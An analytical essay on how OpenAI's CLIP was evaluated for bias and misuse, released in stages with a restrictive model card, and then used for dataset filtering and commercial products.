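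In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason at length before answering. Both models and the earlier o1 scored a perfect 1 for refusing ordinary requests to identify a person. On adversarial requests, o3 scored 0.95, o4-mini 0.88 and o1 0.77. This means o4-mini failed on about one in eight adversarial requests, but OpenAI didn't say whether the names it gave were correct.

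### Finding where a photograph was taken

A photograph can also reveal where somebody lives or spends time. The August paper mentions in its introduction that models like CLIP can work out locations, but it reports no test of this. OpenAI later tested GPT-4V for this ability and found that it generally couldn't place a picture more precisely than the city. The company was somewhat reassured, because this made it less likely that someone could find a person's precise location using the model alone.

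That limit didn't last long. The newer o3 and o4-mini can crop and enlarge parts of a picture and search the web while they reason. *Some People Are Using OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to Find the Location*, an article on the technology site Xataka On, describes a test in which the system identified a street in Chicago from a screenshot. One success doesn't show how often this works, and the person-identification section of the models' system card has no location test to compare it with.

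*Doxing via the Lens* (2025) criticises most recent studies of the problem for using easy or harmless pictures, such as tourist shots of landmarks and natural scenes without people. Somebody who posts a picture of a famous landmark has usually chosen to reveal where they are. The paper examines residential properties because a picture taken at home is a better test of the privacy risk.

OpenAI's more recent set of image tests, introduced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), covers hate, extremism, illicit activity, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content, but not naming people or working out where a photograph was taken. OpenAI used the same set for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and for the vision section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It may well run other tests. For example, it separately measured how often ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and act for a user, refused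 privacy-invading tasks. The agent refused correctly 98.5% of the time, but OpenAI didn't say whether any of those tasks began with a photograph of a stranger.

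## What makes a model "better", and how OpenAI released CLIP

Agarwal and colleagues argued against calling a model "better" on its benchmark scores alone, mainly because nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a model like CLIP, and because a score on one task doesn't measure how the model affects people in a particular setting. They therefore wanted evaluators to test for bias and potential misuse as well as accuracy.

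Accuracy hides harm partly because it counts every mistake equally. Suppose models A and B each sort 10,000 photographs. Model A makes 1,000 mistakes, all harmless confusions between dog breeds. Model B makes 980, but in ten of them it labels a person as an ape. Model B is more accurate, at 90.2% against 90.0%, yet most developers would rather release model A.

The argument draws on earlier work. José Hernández-Orallo's 2017 survey of AI evaluation distinguished scoring a system on particular tasks from measuring abilities that apply across many tasks. This distinction supports the point about general models, but a thorough measure of ability could still leave out who gets hurt. Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky's *The Problem with Metrics Is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) comes closer to the August paper's conclusion. It argues that any metric is a stand-in for what people care about,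 and recommends using several metrics together with qualitative accounts and the views of those affected.

OpenAI's tests support only part of the argument. One accurate model that labels children as criminals is enough to show that accuracy doesn't guarantee fitness for use. Showing that the more accurate model can be the wrong choice requires comparing at least two models, and Agarwal and colleagues ran their bias tests only on ViT-L/14. Less accurate versions of CLIP might have been more biased. The celebrity test did compare four models, and the one that names the most faces is arguably the worst for anyone worried about surveillance, but the researchers didn't use the results to make that point.

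The researchers also proposed no pass mark and no procedure for deciding whether a model is fit to deploy. A company can rank models by accuracy alone, but to rank them on a list of considerations it must decide how much each one counts, and the right weights differ between products. The researchers asked the wider community to develop the missing evaluations. That is reasonable for a five-page paper, but it would have left a company unsure what to do beyond checking accuracy.

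As a defender of benchmarks could point out, most researchers who call a model "better" in a table of results probably mean only "better at this task". But a developer choosing between two free models may have little other information.

### Comparing CLIP with a more accurate model

*The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Meta, included the kind of comparison that the August paper lacked. It compared several sizes of CLIP with BLIP-2, a newer model that did better on standard tests. For example, on Flickr30k, which tests whether a model can match pictures with their captions, BLIP-2 scored 94.9% and CLIP 88%.

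The researchers used faces from two collections of videos whose participants had stated their own age and gender. Each model ranked the 1,000 ImageNet categories plus two human labels, "people" and "face". They marked 20 of the categories as harmful: 18 kinds of ape or monkey, "pig" and "cockroach". They counted a result as harmful if most of a model's top five labels came from those 20.

| | Lighter skin (%) | Darker skin (%) | Ratio | Gap (percentage points) |
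|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models tested | 21.6 | 72.9 | 3.4 | 51.3 |
| BLIP-2 | 6.7 | 44.5 | 6.6 | 37.8 |

Hazirbas and colleagues emphasise the ratio, about 7 for BLIP-2 and 3 for CLIP, and conclude that progress on standard tests doesn't necessarily reduce such disparities. But BLIP-2 gave harmful labels to darker-skinned people much less often than the average model, and its gap in percentage points was smaller. It is hard to see why a darker-skinned person would prefer a model that gave them harmful labels more often just because it also gave lighter-skinned people more of them.

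The gender results don't support a single ranking either. ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, gave harmful results for 57.5% of cisgender women and 27.5% of cisgender men, compared with 33.6% and 45.7% for BLIP-2. Replacing ViT-B/32 with BLIP-2 would therefore reduce harmful results for women but increase them for men. BLIP-2 also assigned lower probabilities to its harmful labels, so an application that ignored low-probability labels would probably hide more of them.

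The very high rates are partly due to the list of labels. Only two labels described a person directly, so at least three of the top five had to be something else, although a few, such as "sunglasses" and "sweatshirt", could fit a photograph of a person. A model could rank "people" and "face" first and still get a harmful result if the next three labels were monkeys. Comparing the models is more useful than looking at the rates alone, because every model was tested with the same list.

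This is decent evidence that a model can be more accurate without being less biased. So is the scaling study, in which the large OpenCLIP model trained on more data was more accurate on ImageNet but labelled far more Black men "criminal". Neither study shows that more accurate models are generally more biased, and the August paper's argument doesn't depend on that.

### What a test of CLIP can tell a developer

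Many developers use CLIP as a component of a larger system, which could inherit its biases. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested this with ten CLIP-style models that had similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each one to the same language model to make a system that could answer questions about pictures and write captions. They trained only a small network between the two parts, leaving the CLIP-style model and the language model unchanged.

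The researchers then calculated 28 rank correlations between bias in the original models and bias in the finished systems. Most were weak, and none was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Ramos and colleagues suggest that fitting different CLIP models to the same language model makes them more alike. The average similarity between the models' representations of a set of images rose from 0.940 before this training to 0.994 afterwards. The finding doesn't cover uses in which CLIP itself picks the label or ranks the pictures. For those uses, Ramos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kshitish Ghate and colleagues, which found that CLIP's biases carry over. The August paper's tests should therefore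 be a better guide to an image search engine built on CLIP than to a chatbot that uses CLIP to process pictures.

Even for image search, an average bias score can mislead. Ramos and colleagues sorted one collection of photographs into groups and measured models' bias within each. The model that ranked fourth least biased on gender over the whole collection was the most biased on pictures containing guitars. A developer whose users mostly search for musicians would have chosen badly if they had relied on the overall score. This supports the August paper's point about context, but also means that tests on FairFace and congressional portraits are a poor substitute for tests on a developer's own pictures.

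### The restrictions in the model card

OpenAI had already asked developers to run such tests. In CLIP's model card, dated seven months before the August paper, it named AI researchers as the main intended users and put every deployed use, commercial or not, out of scope. According to the copy on Hugging Face, OpenAI also advised against uses short of deployment, such as image search in a constrained environment, unless somebody had thoroughly tested the model for that purpose with a fixed list of categories. Its stated reason was that CLIP's performance varied widely with the choice of categories.

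This is close to the procedure missing from the August paper, in which a developer first sets the list of categories and then tests the model on the kind of pictures it will handle. But a developer who does this loses much of what made CLIP attractive. OpenAI's announcement had promoted the model as suitable for "nearly arbitrary visual classification tasks", and users can't type whatever they like if the categories have to be set and tested first.

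OpenAI treated surveillance and face recognition more strictly, ruling them out "regardless of performance of the model". This is the strongest form of the August paper's argument, because no accuracy score could make these uses acceptable. The model card excludes them "always", but OpenAI's stated reason was that they could be premature "currently", because there were no testing norms or checks to ensure fair use. That reason would no longer apply if somebody developed the norms.

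The card also limits use to English, the only language in which OpenAI had purposefully trained or evaluated CLIP. OpenAI did not intend anyone to use the training data as the basis for a commercial or deployed model, and said it would not release the data.

None of this appears in the licence. OpenAI published CLIP's code under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. It is less clear which licence covers the weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Cubert's *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)* (2026), a page for a copy of one CLIP model, notes that OpenAI offers the weights through the same code without a separate licence statement, and so lists the licence as "unknown". Other companies treat the weights as covered by the MIT License too.

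A developer could also miss the restrictions. OpenAI links to the model card on the front page of the code repository but doesn't repeat the card's restrictions there. The page's sample code downloads a model automatically and classifies a picture in about a dozen lines.

### Releasing the weights in stages

In the abstract of *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, OpenAI announced that it was releasing CLIP's code and pre-trained weights. It published the weights over 15 months, releasing the largest models late in that period.

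| Date | Models released | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | RN50, ViT-B/32 | 102, 151 |
| March 2021 | RN101, RN50x4 | 120, 178 |
| July 2021 | RN50x16, ViT-B/16 | 291, 150 |
| January 2022 | RN50x64, ViT-L/14 | 623, 428 |
| April 2022 | ViT-L/14 for larger images | 428 |

A file of ViT-L/14's weights was added to Hugging Face on 26 January 2022, according to a commit history published under OpenAI's name (OpenAI, 2022). This makes the January 2022 date more credible, but doesn't rule out an earlier release elsewhere.

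If the date is right, ViT-L/14, the model behind the August paper's bias results, was not public when the paper appeared. A sceptic could have repeated the FairFace test only on another model, such as ViT-B/16, released the month before. The choice of model could matter a great deal, since Berg and colleagues later found almost no animal labels with ViT-B/16. The two models that did best at naming celebrities, ViT-L/14 and RN50x64, came out about five months after the paper.

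Releasing smaller models first can give a developer time to look for problems before the stronger ones are available. OpenAI may have staged the release for this reason, or it may have published each model when it was convenient. The August paper doesn't mention the stages or explain what the company learned between them.

### How people used the released models

In 2021, the volunteer group LAION used CLIP to build the dataset LAION-400M. LAION wanted public counterparts to OpenAI's unreleased training data and to models such as CLIP. It collected images and their captions from the web, used CLIP to measure the similarity between each image and its caption, and discarded pairs that scored below 0.3.

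Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe showed in *Multimodal datasets* (2021) how this could go wrong, using a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. CLIP gave a similarity of 0.28 to a caption describing a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag, and 0.31 to one describing a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit with the flag. LAION's rule would have discarded the accurate caption and kept the sexist one. In an ordinary classification with only those two labels, the same gap would make the "housewife" label about 20 times as probable as the other.

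The researchers wrote these captions themselves and didn't measure how often such reversals happened among LAION's real pairs. But they also found pornography and racist slurs in the collection, so the filter had let through a lot of harmful material.

Birhane and colleagues quoted the model card and suggested that CLIP was never intended for filtering training data. LAION could have answered that it was doing research, which OpenAI had released CLIP for, and that filtering data isn't deploying a product. But people trained other models on the filtered data and deployed some of them. LAION used the same method for its next dataset, LAION-5B, which Schuhmann (2022) describes as containing more than 5.8 billion image-text pairs filtered with an existing CLIP model.

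Commercial use has conflicted more clearly with the model card. Qualcomm's *OpenAI-Clip* offers ViT-B/16 for devices with Qualcomm chips and lists image search and content moderation among its applications. Roboflow, which sells computer vision tools, describes OpenAI's model as free for commercial use. The license may well allow this, but the card puts every commercial deployment out of scope.

OpenAI released CLIP for study, but it became a standard component. *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* (Wortsman, 2023) reports that a CLIP-style model was the third most downloaded model on Hugging Face in January 2023. In August 2026, the Hugging Face page for ViT-L/14 showed about 6.4 million downloads in the previous month. Downloads aren't a count of products or users, because automated systems may download the same model repeatedly and some of the demand comes from research.

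### CLIP among OpenAI's other releases

OpenAI had handled its language models differently. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version of GPT-2, citing fears of misuse. It then released progressively larger versions, ending with the full model that November. Five of the six people who wrote "Evaluating CLIP", all except Agarwal, worked on the company's report on this staged release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API, a service that runs the model on the company's computers, so that it could monitor customers and cut off those who broke its rules.

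In July 2021, OpenAI published a paper on Codex, a model that writes computer code. The paper included an analysis of hazards, such as programmers trusting faulty code. Krueger, Radford and Brundage were among its authors. OpenAI offered Codex through an API as well.

In March 2022, OpenAI published *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse*, whose authors included Agarwal, Krueger and Brundage. It reported that existing benchmarks often failed to reflect the risks OpenAI saw in practice, much the same complaint as the August paper's. It also described catching customers who used GPT-3 for purposes such as promoting dubious medical products. OpenAI could see this because the requests passed through its own service, but it has no comparable way to see what people do with CLIP on their own computers.

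"Evaluating CLIP" mentions neither CLIP's model card nor any release policy. It cites the GPT-2 report only for its findings on gender bias, and it compares CLIP with GPT-3 without noting that OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind an API. The paper and the model card do share authors, the FairFace test and similar wording about "class design". The same thinking probably shaped both documents, but these similarities don't show that the test results changed any release decision.

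### Open weights with a warning

Open weights let outsiders check OpenAI's work, and the August paper's appeal for community exploration would have meant little without them. Schwemmer and colleagues had shown that researchers can test a closed commercial service by sending it pictures, but some later studies needed more access. Berg and colleagues trained artificial words to go in front of CLIP's labels, and Ramos and colleagues connected CLIP-style models to a language model. Both would be very hard to do through an ordinary API. Outsiders who have the weights also don't need the developer's permission to publish unfavorable results.

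But a warning doesn't bind anyone. OpenAI can't withdraw the copies that people already have, and it can't make CLIP refuse to identify people from their faces, as it later made GPT-4V do. The companies that offer CLIP for commercial products don't appear to have faced any consequences for going beyond the uses covered by the model card.

Withholding the weights might only have delayed these uses. Google had already trained a similar model, ALIGN, on more than a billion image-text pairs from the web, so OpenAI wasn't the only organisation that could build one. But LAION, a volunteer group, had far fewer resources than Google and relied on CLIP to filter the data from which others trained open replacements. Because OpenAI's release made these replacements easier to build, their existence is only weak evidence that the release made no difference.

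OpenAI could have compromised by releasing CLIP's weights under a restrictive licence. Birhane and colleagues credited LAION with letting outsiders examine a kind of dataset that large companies usually keep private, but suggested limiting such datasets to non-commercial research. A similar licence for CLIP would have let academics run the same tests and given OpenAI grounds to act against a company that sold the model for content moderation. It would have done less to prevent surveillance, because an organisation that uses CLIP privately to identify people has little reason to tell anyone.
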